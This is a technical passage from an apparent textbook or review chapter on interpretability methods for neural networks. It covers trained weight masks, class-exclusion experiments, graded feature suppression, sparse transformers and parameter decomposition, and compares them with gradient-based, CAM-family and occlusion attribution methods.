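*U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are random numbers between 0 and 1. The mask's entry *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if *s<sub>i</sub>* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The network runs with *b<sub>i</sub>*, but the training step calculates its adjustments as if the entry were *s<sub>i</sub>*, which, unlike *b<sub>i</sub>*, changes smoothly with the logit. This method is called a straight-through estimator, and its adjustments are only approximate.

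The formula gives each weight exactly the intended probability. The value *s<sub>i</sub>* is above 0.5 when *U*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *U*<sub>2</sub> raised to the power *e*<sup>*l<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. Averaged over all values of *U*<sub>2</sub>, the probability of this is 1 − 1/(*e*<sup>*l<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + 1), which equals σ(*l<sub>i</sub>*).

The penalty lowers every logit by the same amount, while the error on the task raises the logits of the weights that the task needs. If the penalty's strength, *α*, is too small, the mask keeps unneeded weights, and unrelated functions appear to share them. If *α* is too large, the mask loses weights that the task does need. Csordás and colleagues choose *α* by training a mask on the network's full original task. They raise *α* until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it until the masked network has, say, 95% of its original accuracy.

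The toy network has seven weights. Suppose the task is to classify both *a* and *b* correctly and the biases stay in place. The network then needs the weights from *g* to A, from *x*<sub>2</sub> to *h*<sub>3</sub> and from *h*<sub>3</sub> to B, plus the two weights that run through one of the duplicates. The other duplicate's weights add nothing, so the penalty removes them. This leaves a working network of five weights, whereas only three appeared necessary in the map of single removals.

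There are two such masks, one for each duplicate, and chance decides which one training finds. They share three of the seven weights that appear in at least one of them, so their intersection over union, a common measure of overlap, is 43%. A reader who saw only one mask might conclude that *h*<sub>1</sub> matters and *h*<sub>2</sub> does not.

The task must also be chosen carefully. If *a* were the only example, the mask could remove all seven weights, because the bias alone gives A a logit of 2 and the network would always answer A.

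### Learning addition twice

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks reuse modules by training them to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units. Both pairs need the same operation, so the efficient solution is to use the same hidden weights for both.

After training a network on both sums, they trained a mask for each pair. They then inverted each mask, removing the weights it had kept and restoring those it had removed. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for an ordinary feedforward network and for an LSTM, which works in several steps and carries information from one to the next. Guessing would give 1%.

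| Weights left in the network | Feedforward, pair 1 | Feedforward, pair 2 | LSTM, pair 1 | LSTM, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the mask for pair 1 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those in the mask for pair 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except those | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The weights in each mask are sufficient for their own pair but nearly useless for the other. Removing the weights in pair 1's mask from the feedforward network cuts accuracy on pair 1 to 20% but leaves accuracy on pair 2 at 94%. So the network has learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights.

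This result overstates the separation because the pairs have separate inputs and outputs, so inverting the mask for pair 1 also cuts that pair's own connections to them. Another version of the test inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and kept all the input and output weights that the full task needs. The feedforward network then scored 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2, and the LSTM scored 16% and 97%. The hidden layers therefore do separate the two pairs, though less cleanly in the feedforward network.

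Csordás and colleagues tested whether the method can detect shared weights. They edited a trained network by copying one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers, as they should.

By contrast, when networks used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, the masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers removed the weights for addition, accuracy on multiplication fell to 69% in the feedforward network and to 6% in the LSTM. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same function.

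A mask can also show that a network handles some examples of a task separately from others. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then trained masks on subsets of the commands. In one subset, "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from that subset, although the same rules govern all the commands. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump action. If the LSTM had used general rules, it should have needed those weights for the commands in the subset too, so it had probably learned many combinations one by one.

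### Leaving out one class

The same method can produce a map for an image classifier. Csordás and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include airplanes, birds, cats and ships, and proceeded in four stages:

1. They trained a control mask on all ten classes, to find the weights that the network uses at all.
2. They trained another mask on the same images without one class, such as airplanes. Weights that served only airplanes now had no use, so the penalty removed them.
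3. They fixed the output layer's part of this mask to match the control mask. Otherwise, the training could simply have disconnected the "airplane" output, which would say nothing about how the network detects airplanes.
4. They tested the masked network on images of all ten classes and compared its answers with those of the control.

Repeating this for every class gave 11 masks, including the control. Training them took far less computation than removing weights one at a time would have. The smaller main network has about 390,000 weights, so testing the removal of each one on 10,000 images would take 3.9 billion forward passes. Training 11 masks for 20,000 steps, with 128 images per step, takes about 28 million forward passes, each followed by a backward pass that takes more computation and is used to compute the adjustments.

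They displayed the results as differences between confusion matrices. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each answer, and shows how often the network gives each answer to each class. Subtracting the control's matrix from the masked network's matrix shows where the answers went. With invented numbers, the picture for airplanes might look like this, in percentage points:

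| True class | "Airplane" | "Bird" | "Ship" | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −50 | +18 | +25 | +7 |
| Bird | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Ship | −3 | 0 | +2 | +1 |

Every row adds up to zero because each image still gets exactly one answer. Lost accuracy is negative here, the reverse of the sign convention for inhibition effects. A map of only each class's accuracy would include the −50 but not the rise in "bird" and "ship" answers.

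In the smaller network, leaving a class out of a mask's training lowered accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% and had little effect on the others. The drop reached almost 100% for some classes in ResNet-110, a 110-layer network that classified 93% of images correctly before masking. Each mask mainly harmed the class left out of its training, so neither general damage to the network nor the fragility of particular classes can explain the pattern.

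Most of the misclassified airplanes were labeled as birds or ships, probably because images of all three tend to have a blue background. Leaving out cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. Trucks and cars were also closely linked. These patterns were similar across the networks, so Csordás and colleagues suggest that they come mainly from the images rather than the networks' design.

Dropout made the networks rely more on weights exclusive to a class. The losses were roughly 30–40% smaller in a copy of the smaller network trained without dropout. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout made single channels matter less. The two findings could both be true if dropout spreads the evidence for a class over many weights, since removing a few would then do little harm but removing the whole set would do a lot.

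The experiment may still overstate how many weights serve one class *exclusively*. During training without airplanes, the answer "airplane" is always wrong, so any weight that raises the airplane score adds a little to the error. Training can then remove that weight even if it is slightly useful for birds. Keeping the output layer fixed prevents only the most direct form of this. Some of the lost accuracy may come from training the mask to avoid the answer "airplane", not just from removing weights the other classes didn't need.

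### How far to trust a mask

Masks would be of little use if training them again on the same network gave very different results. Csordás and colleagues tested this on ten copies of the smaller image network, trained without dropout. For each copy, they chose ten random pairs of classes and trained two masks per pair. The average intersection over union between the two masks was 93%, so chance had little influence on the result.

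But two training runs can agree even when other sets of weights would work equally well. In the double-addition network, the researchers inverted one pair's mask in the hidden layers, removing the weights it had kept, and left the input and output layers unmasked. The network still got about 90% of the sums right for both pairs. The researchers suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem, but they could not explain why these work only with the full input and output layers. A mask therefore identifies weights that are sufficient for a task under a given penalty, but it does not show that the network needs them.

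Redundancy can also make a mask fail outright. Suppose that ten weights are interchangeable and the task needs only one of them. If each has a 40% probability of staying, at least one will be present in 99.4% of the masks drawn during training, so the error stays low. But all ten are below the one-half threshold, so the final mask removes them all. Csordás and colleagues had this problem on the command-translation task. Their network represented each word by a long list of numbers, which gave it many interchangeable input weights, and the threshold removed the whole input layer. They fixed this by shortening the lists to 16 numbers.

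Training a mask may build a function instead of finding one, because masks can produce working subnetworks even in networks with random weights. To test this, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early or only the late layers of several trained networks. If a mask had changed how its layers worked, those layers would no longer fit the unmasked ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network on the double-addition task, but a smaller version behaved normally.

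Béna and Goodman (2021) compared masks with other measures in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They built networks from two densely connected halves of 100 units each and varied the number of connections between them. Each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. To do this, each half needs to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its own digit is odd or even.

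They then trained a mask to report only one digit, keeping the 5% of weights with the highest scores instead of using a penalty. To measure how far a half had specialised, they compared its share of the mask for its own digit with its share of the mask for the other digit, using a formula of the same form as the selectivity index. They also applied this formula to other quantities, including how well a newly trained output layer could read each digit from five units attached to a half, and how similar a half's activity remained when only one of the digits changed.

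All the measures rose as the halves became less connected, but they began to rise at different points. The measures based on activity and on the new output layer showed specialisation only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves remained. The mask measure rose gradually from the start and increased substantially below about 11%. A network with 5% of the connections would therefore look fairly specialised on the mask measure but hardly specialised on the others.

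Béna and Goodman warn that the mask measure depends on choices such as the learning rate and the length of training. They chose the 5% figure so that the measure would reach its maximum in the least connected networks, which makes its exact values hard to interpret. Masking also produced working subnetworks in untrained networks, although those in trained networks performed substantially better.

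The journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), drops the mask measure and measures specialisation using activity, a trained readout and the removal of whole halves. Moderate separation again produced little specialisation. Halves specialised more when they had few units or few connections to each other, and less when the two digits were often the same. Specialisation also changed as the network ran. When there were many connections between the halves, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. A map of a network that works in steps may therefore be accurate at one step but not the next.

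### Suppressing weights by degrees

A mask either keeps a weight or removes it, so it doesn't show how much suppression a class can withstand. *SALVE* measures this with graded suppression, using features instead of a search over individual weights. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations of a layer as a combination of features, only a few of which are active on any input. For each class, the experimenter picks the feature with the strongest average activity. The method then weakens the weights of the final layer according to how closely their units are involved in that feature:

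*w*′<sub>*ij*</sub> = *w<sub>ij</sub>* × max(0, 1 − *α*|*c<sub>j</sub>*|)

Here *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight from unit *j* to class *i*, *c<sub>j</sub>* is the unit's share in the feature, and *α* is the strength of suppression. Units with no share in the feature keep their weights unchanged.

The critical suppression threshold is the value of *α* at which the weighted sum for the correct class, excluding the bias, falls to zero. A low threshold means the class relies heavily on the feature. If *z* is the original sum and *R* is the same sum with each term multiplied by |*c<sub>j</sub>*|, the threshold is roughly *z*/*R*.

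This estimate can be far too low. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the logit for "church" and another adds 1, and their shares in the feature are 0.5 and 0.1. Then *z* is 4, *R* is 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, and the estimated threshold is 2.5. But the first weight reaches zero at *α* = 2 and can't fall any further. The second reaches zero only at *α* = 10, which is the true threshold. *SALVE* therefore also computes the threshold numerically. The estimate worked well for most images in ResNet-18, the convolutional network *SALVE* tested, but badly in a vision transformer.

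Weakly suppressing the "church" feature in ResNet-18 had almost no effect. Past a certain strength, accuracy on churches dropped sharply to near zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes changed little. This threshold varied by class. Repeating the experiment with ten autoencoders gave nearly identical curves for churches, even though each had learned different features.

One feature was active on tower shapes, both in churches and in old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which have other distinctive parts such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, so the feature had been causing some errors on that class.

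The thresholds also depend on the batch size used to train the classifier. With batches of 8 to 16 images, suppression could bring accuracy on every class close to zero. With batches of 64 to 128, many thresholds were higher and some classes could not be fully suppressed. Sometimes accuracy fell and then partly recovered as suppression increased.

The threshold excludes images on which the sum never reaches zero, so a class that is hard to suppress may appear to rely on its feature more than it does. The network changes its answer when another class scores higher than the correct one, which can happen well before the sum reaches zero. The gap between these two points was larger in the vision transformer. The evidence so far comes from the final layer of classifiers with 10 or 100 classes, where features are likely to match classes unusually well. With 100 classes, the features overlapped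 more and strong suppression had more side effects.

### Making weights easier to separate

Masks and graded edits work on an existing network, but a network can also be trained so that its weights are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They then used masks to find the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could perform each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

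They also removed only the components in a circuit, which severely impaired the task, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary. This is stronger evidence than a mask alone, and it suggests that these models contain fewer spare copies than the double-addition network.

But Drori repeated the experiment in 2026 and found that such small circuits can be unfaithful to the whole model's computation. Forcing weights to zero also reduces performance, though Gao and colleagues found that larger models offer a better trade-off. They also trained some sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between the two. This might allow researchers to study a dense model through its sparse counterpart.

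Sparse models may make it worthwhile to examine weights one at a time again. In a dense model, a single weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model used as a control.

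Parameter decomposition tries to deal with shared weights without retraining the network. A mask has to assign a whole weight to a function, but one weight may be partly responsible for two. Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these four weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

The inputs (1, 1) give the outputs (4, 4), and the inputs (1, −1) give (2, −2). Every weight contributes in both cases, so no mask can separate them. But the table of weights is the sum of two simpler tables, one with 2 in every cell and one with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Only the first contributes to the output for (1, 1), and only the second contributes to the output for (1, −1). Suppressing either table therefore removes one function and leaves the other intact.

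In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and others proposed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, a way to find such components. The components have to add up to the network's original weights, as few as possible should be active on any one input, and each should be simple. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, a successor from the same year, uses components that each consist of one input pattern and one output pattern, like the two tables above. It estimates how much each component matters by suppressing components at random, which makes it more robust and means it needs less compute on larger networks. Researchers have since extended it to small language models, including GPT-2.

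### Weights that only do harm

A weight can have a large effect without serving any function. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. One of their examples is "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

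Such a connection can arise because the model has 4,096 tokens and a logit for each, but the direct path from tokens to logits runs through a list of only 256 numbers. The model therefore can't set every connection independently, and useful connections create unwanted ones. These unwanted connections, which Turner and colleagues call interference weights, are a consequence of superposition.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is a "virtual weight", the product of several of the model's stored weights. Writing out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Suppressing a virtual weight shows what that connection does, but no edit to a single stored weight would have the same effect.

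Turner and colleagues measured a virtual weight's *effectiveness*, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much the model's average error rises without it. Helpfulness is the same quantity as Mozer and Smolensky's relevance from the 1980s, and it is negative for a harmful weight. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of data because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

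The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its effectiveness or helpfulness. The connection to "utions" was larger than the one to "E", but it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths in the model usually overrode it. Effectiveness was a better guide to helpfulness. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, and the top ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight, but at moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together.

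An inhibition map of such a model will therefore include some entries that look like functions but are side effects of limited space. Keeping the signs helps identify them, provided the experimenter measures the error as well as the logits. In a map of logits alone, the connection to "utions" would look like a part of the model that completes words ending in "utions".

Most virtual weights have almost no effect on the model's error. Removing the least effective 70% raised the error by 0.01, which lowered the typical probability the model gave to the right token by about 1% of its value. Removing 85% raised the error by less than 0.1, which lowered that probability by less than about 10% of its value. But the remaining weights are too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness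 would require 2.4% of the virtual weights, which is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that better ways of scoring the weights won't help much, and that the model has to be divided into different components first.

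## How inhibition maps compare with gradient and heatmap methods

Many other methods also map what mattered to a network's answer. They differ in whether they map pixels, units or weights, and in what they measure. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change, some the effect of removing a part completely, and some assign each part a share of the output. Two maps can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The table sorts the main methods by both properties.

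| Method | What it maps | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition map | Units or weights | The removal of each one |
| Gradient estimate | Units or weights | A tiny change, scaled up to predict a removal |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels or units | A share of the output |
| Parameter-space saliency | Filters | A tiny change |
| Grad-CAG | Weights of a network that stores an image | A tiny change, scaled up |
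| CAM | Image regions | A share of the logit |
| Grad-CAM | Image regions | A tiny change to each channel |
| Ablation-CAM | Image regions | The removal of each channel |
| Occlusion | Image regions | The removal of part of the input |

### Estimating removals from gradients

Let *m*(*w*) be the recorded output as a function of one weight, with everything else fixed. The gradient ∂*m*/∂*w* is the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, the effect of removing the weight would be the rate times the weight:

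*E*(*w*) = *m*(*w*) − *m*(0) ≈ *w* × ∂*m*/∂*w*

The estimate for a unit uses the unit's activation in place of the weight. In a fully connected layer, this estimate equals the sum of the estimates for the unit's outgoing weights. If the unit is set to a value *r* instead of zero, the estimate uses the activation minus *r* in place of the activation. When *r* is the unit's activation on another input, researchers call the estimate attribution patching.

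Gradient methods are faster than inhibition. A backward pass computes one output's gradient for every weight at once. In the digit network, one forward and one backward pass per image replace 15,981 forward passes. A table of all ten logits takes ten backward passes, one per logit, which is still far less computation. In the language model GPT-2 small, *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts about 10,000 connections between components. Patching them all takes one forward pass per connection, while the gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of connections.

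The estimate is exact where the output changes linearly. On input *b* of the toy network, the gradient of the logit for A with respect to *g* is −2 and *g* is 1, so the estimate is −2, which matches the measured effect. On input *a*, the gradient for *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 because *g*'s weighted sum is −1 and a tiny change to *h*<sub>1</sub> leaves *g* at 0. Removing *h*<sub>1</sub> alone also has no effect, so both methods give 0 and neither detects the duplicates.

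A flat stretch can also keep the gradient from revealing a unit that has no duplicate. Suppose a single unit with a weight of −2 into *g* replaced *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. The gradient on *a* would still be 0, but removing the unit would raise *g* to 1 and lower the logit for A by 2.

A gradient estimate gets the size of an effect wrong when the output doesn't change at a constant rate. On *b*, removing *g* lowers the probability of B from 0.82 to 0.38, an effect of 0.44. The gradient estimate is 0.30, because the probability falls faster as it approaches 0.5.

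Using the network's error as the output creates another problem, because training stops where the gradient of the error is close to zero. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found attribution patching unsuitable for converged models because the remaining gradient on any batch of inputs is mostly noise.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with its average along a path. The experimenter raises the activations from their replacement values to their actual values in small steps and computes the gradient at each step:

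*IG<sub>i</sub>* = (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂*m*/∂*a<sub>i</sub>* at *r* + *t*(*a* − *r*)) d*t*

Here *a* lists the actual activations, *r* lists the replacement values, and *t* runs from 0 to 1 along the path.

On input *a*, suppose *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> rise together from 0 to 1. Until they reach 0.5, *g* is active and the gradient for each is 2. After that, *g* and both gradients are zero. Each gradient averages 1 over the path, so each duplicate gets one point, and the two points add up to the joint effect of 2. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path, a property called completeness.

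These values match those from Shapley's formula and have the same drawback. In the network that needs both units, each unit's gradient is 0 on the first half of the path and 2 on the second half, so each unit again gets one point.

The result also depends on which activations change. If only *h*<sub>1</sub> rises while *h*<sub>2</sub> stays at 1, *g* never becomes active and *h*<sub>1</sub> gets a score of 0. When only one component changes, completeness guarantees that the integral equals the effect of removing that component. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* used this version with 32 steps and found a correlation above 0.9995 with average-value ablation in every network tested. As the paper acknowledges, the two quantities are mathematically identical, so the correlation shows only that 32 steps approximate the integral well. This version is slower than removal because each component needs 32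 forward and backward passes instead of one forward pass.

Moving all the activations together takes much less compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a version for language models that averages the gradient at a few points between two inputs and scores every component at once. It also describes relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass and replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total score from one layer to the next.

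### Parameter-space saliency

Gradients can also show which parts of a network are responsible for a mistake. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) took a misclassified image, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and averaged the absolute values over each filter. They used images from outside the training set, on which the gradients are not close to zero.

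The raw averages mostly reflected depth, because filters in early layers had larger gradients on almost every image. Levin and colleagues therefore standardised them:

*ŝ<sub>k</sub>* = (*s<sub>k</sub>* − *μ<sub>k</sub>*) / *σ<sub>k</sub>*

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the filter's average gradient on this image, and *μ<sub>k</sub>* and *σ<sub>k</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of *s<sub>k</sub>* over the validation images. Suppose an early filter has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a late one has 0.01 and 0.005. If their gradients on an image are 0.35 and 0.03, the early filter scores 1 and the late one scores 4, even though the late filter's gradient is less than a tenth as large. The standardised scores pick out filters that are unusually sensitive on one image and leave out those that matter for every image.

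They tested the scores by switching off the highest-scoring filters in ResNet-50, including the biases that would otherwise have kept them active. With 100 filters off, confidence in the wrong answer fell by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Confidence in the right answer rose most with about 20 filters off. Switching off about 30, roughly 0.1% of the network's filters, corrected the most misclassified images (12%), and removing more made the results worse.

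A low correction rate is not surprising, because the score ignores the gradient's sign. A large gradient means that changing the filter would reduce the error, but the change needed may be to strengthen the filter rather than remove it. Levin and colleagues also ran a test better suited to a gradient, in which they adjusted the flagged filters by one training step on a single misclassified image. Adjusting the 150 highest-scoring filters corrected as many images as adjusting the whole network.

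The adjustment also helped with images that it did not use but that had similar scores. The network tended to confuse the same two classes on these images. One group contained photographs of beagles and basset hounds taken from above or without the legs in view, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds. Adjusting the highest-scoring filters corrected more of these related images than adjusting random or low-scoring filters.

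Levin and colleagues linked filters to image regions by multiplying the chosen filters' scores by 100 and measuring the distance between this altered list of scores and the real one. They then computed the gradient of that distance with respect to each pixel. Small changes to the pixels with the largest gradients would most affect the chosen filters' scores relative to the others.

In one photograph, ResNet-50 mistook a great white shark for a killer whale. The method highlighted a seal and a boat, and the researchers masked parts of the picture:

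| Masked area | Probability of "great white shark" | Probability of "killer whale" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 78% |
| Seal | 12% | 53% |
| Seal and boat | 44% | 24% |
| Seal, boat and less strongly highlighted areas | 59% | 13% |

Masking the seal alone did not correct the answer, which suggests that the network was not simply mistaking the seal for a killer whale. Many of ImageNet's killer whale photographs contain man-made structures that look like the boat, so the network may have learned to associate the combination of seal and boat with killer whales. Pasting the highlighted region into 40 other shark photographs raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, though only by 3.75% on average.

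The scores of the ten chosen filters dropped by up to 80% as the mask grew. Some of this drop would probably have happened with any mask that corrected the answer, because the gradients of the loss shrink as the right answer becomes more probable. A test on many images is better evidence that the highlighted regions matter. Masking the highlighted areas outside the main object raised the probability of the right class on average, while masking the same number of random pixels had no significant effect.

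### Grad-CAG

Janik and Byra (2026), in *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification*, apply the gradient estimate to an unusual kind of classifier. They store each image as a small network that takes a position in the picture and outputs the colour there. A separate classifier then receives the small network's weights, instead of pixels, and names the object. Their method, Grad-CAG, scores each of these weights for a class *i*:

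*S<sub>j</sub>* = |*φ<sub>j</sub>* × ∂*c<sub>i</sub>*/∂*φ<sub>j</sub>*|

Here *φ<sub>j</sub>* is a weight of the small network and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's logit. This is the estimate derived above without its sign, so it doesn't distinguish weights that count against the class from weights that support it. The scored weights are the classifier's input, so Grad-CAG is closer to a saliency map than to an inhibition map of the classifier.

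Janik and Byra removed weights from the small networks in different orders and measured how well each network still reproduced its picture. Removing the highest-scoring weights quickly ruined the picture. Removing the lowest-scoring weights at first did about as much damage as random removal, but once more than about 40% of the weights were gone, it preserved the picture better than removing the smallest weights did. With 60% gone, the objects were still roughly recognisable.

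This test shows that the scores identify weights that matter for the picture, but they are supposed to measure importance for the classifier. A more direct test would give the pruned weights to the classifier and check whether its answer changed. The replacement value is also a problem. The classifier receives the difference between each weight and a starting value shared by all the images, so a weight equal to its starting value adds nothing to the input. Grad-CAG instead estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero, which can still give the classifier a nonzero input.

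Janik and Byra also turned the scores into heatmaps by removing the lowest-scoring 60% of the weights and highlighting the parts of the picture that changed least. They compared these heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 200 images. The hottest point fell on the object in 35% of images, compared with 22% when they removed the smallest weights and 15% when they removed random ones. On some pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the heatmap highlighted the fishing net. This lowers the localisation score, but the heatmap may correctly show that the classifier has learned to associate tench with nets.

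### From channel removal to a heatmap

Class activation mapping, or CAM, turns the channels of a convolutional layer into a heatmap for one class. Each channel produces a small grid of activations that shows where in the image its feature appears. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and give their common form:

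*L<sup>c</sup>* = ReLU(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *A<sup>k</sup>*)

Here *A<sup>k</sup>* is the grid of channel *k*, and *α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* is the channel's importance for class *c*. The method adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The main difference between versions is how they choose *α*:

- The original CAM, from 2016, takes *α* from the classifier itself. This works only if the network averages each channel over all positions and feeds the averages straight into a final linear layer, whose weights then serve as *α*.
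- Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel, averaged over positions. This works for ordinary convolutional networks too.
- Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, introduced in response to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps, removes the channel. If *S<sub>c</sub>* is the intact score and *S<sub>c,k</sub>* is the score with channel *k* at zero, then *α* = (*S<sub>c</sub>* − *S<sub>c,k</sub>*) / *S<sub>c</sub>*.

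The numerator in Ablation-CAM is the inhibition effect of channel *k* on a single image. Averaging it over the images of a class would give one cell of an inhibition map.

Suppose a network has two channels, each with a 2 × 2 grid of activations. Channel 1 has an activation of 4 at the top left, channel 2 has an activation of 2 at the bottom right, and all other activations are zero. The channel averages are 1 and 0.5, so with final weights of 3 and 2, the logit is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

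| Method | *α* for channel 1 | *α* for channel 2 | Heat at top left | Heat at bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 3 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 |

CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap on different scales, with the top left three times as hot as the bottom right. In Ablation-CAM, the top left is six times as hot. The effect of removing a channel already depends on how active the channel is, and multiplying that effect by the channel's activation grid counts the activity twice. So even in a linear network, using removal instead of gradients changes the heatmap.

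None of these heatmaps shows what would happen if part of the image were missing. Ablation-CAM removes a whole channel and assigns its effect to the places where the channel was active. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to read positions in the grid as positions in the image, although convolutional networks do roughly preserve location. The final ReLU also discards any region where evidence against the class outweighs evidence for it, so a channel like *g* can lower the heat elsewhere but never appear itself. Finer-CAM, one of the methods in Eshghi and colleagues' review, comes closer to the logit difference by explaining why one class scores higher than a similar one.

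Desai and Ramaswamy compared the heatmaps by keeping only the hottest pixels of each image, hiding the rest, and measuring how much the network's confidence in the class fell. A smaller fall is better, because it means that the kept pixels contain more of the evidence. Desai and Ramaswamy report these average falls on ImageNet:

| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
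| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.5% | 40.3% |
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| AlexNet | 50% | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% |

Ablation-CAM does better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers between the channels and the logits. The score can level off in these networks, which makes the gradient misleading. ResNet-50 has only averaging and one linear layer after its last channels, so the gradient is accurate and the two methods perform almost equally well.

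Hiding most of an image also makes it unlike anything in the training data. Keeping 50% of the pixels instead of 20% made no difference for AlexNet, so much of its lost confidence may come from the hiding itself. A fair comparison also needs to keep the same number of pixels for each method. Earlier research had found that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did better than the original. Desai and Ramaswamy kept 20% of the pixels and found that Grad-CAM++ did much worse than Ablation-CAM on VGG-16, with confidence falling by 61.3% compared with 41.5%. They think the earlier comparison favoured Grad-CAM++ because its heatmaps covered a larger area.

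Eshghi and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different tests. The network's confidence after pixels are hidden measures whether it used a region, while overlap with the object's outline measures whether the region contains the object. A heatmap can score well on one test and badly on the other if the network relies on the background.

Ablation-CAM needs one forward pass per channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, though only the layers after that one have to run again. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reports that gradient-free methods need hundreds or even thousands of forward passes. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), Ablation-CAM's weights approximate Shapley values but do not add up to the output as Shapley values do. Because Ablation-CAM removes channels one at a time, duplicate channels get a weight of zero, so a heatmap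 can be blank where several channels detect the same decisive feature.

### Occlusion

In occlusion, the experimenter leaves the network intact and suppresses part of the input, for example by covering one square of the image at a time. Levin and colleagues used occlusion when they masked the seal and boat. Covering a digit image one 4-by-4-pixel square at a time takes 49 forward passes, plus one for the intact image, regardless of the network's size.

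In the toy network, setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to zero on input *a* silences both duplicates, so it lowers the logit for A by 2, just as removing them together does. Occlusion therefore finds an effect that single removals and gradients both miss, but it doesn't show whether the signal from *x*<sub>1</sub> passes through *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> or both.

Occlusion also requires a value to replace the covered pixels, and that replacement may add new evidence to the image. Painting over the left side of an eight with the background colour can leave something that looks like a three. The network's new answer then reflects the resemblance to a three as well as the missing strokes. Li and Janson call the same problem inside a network spoofing.

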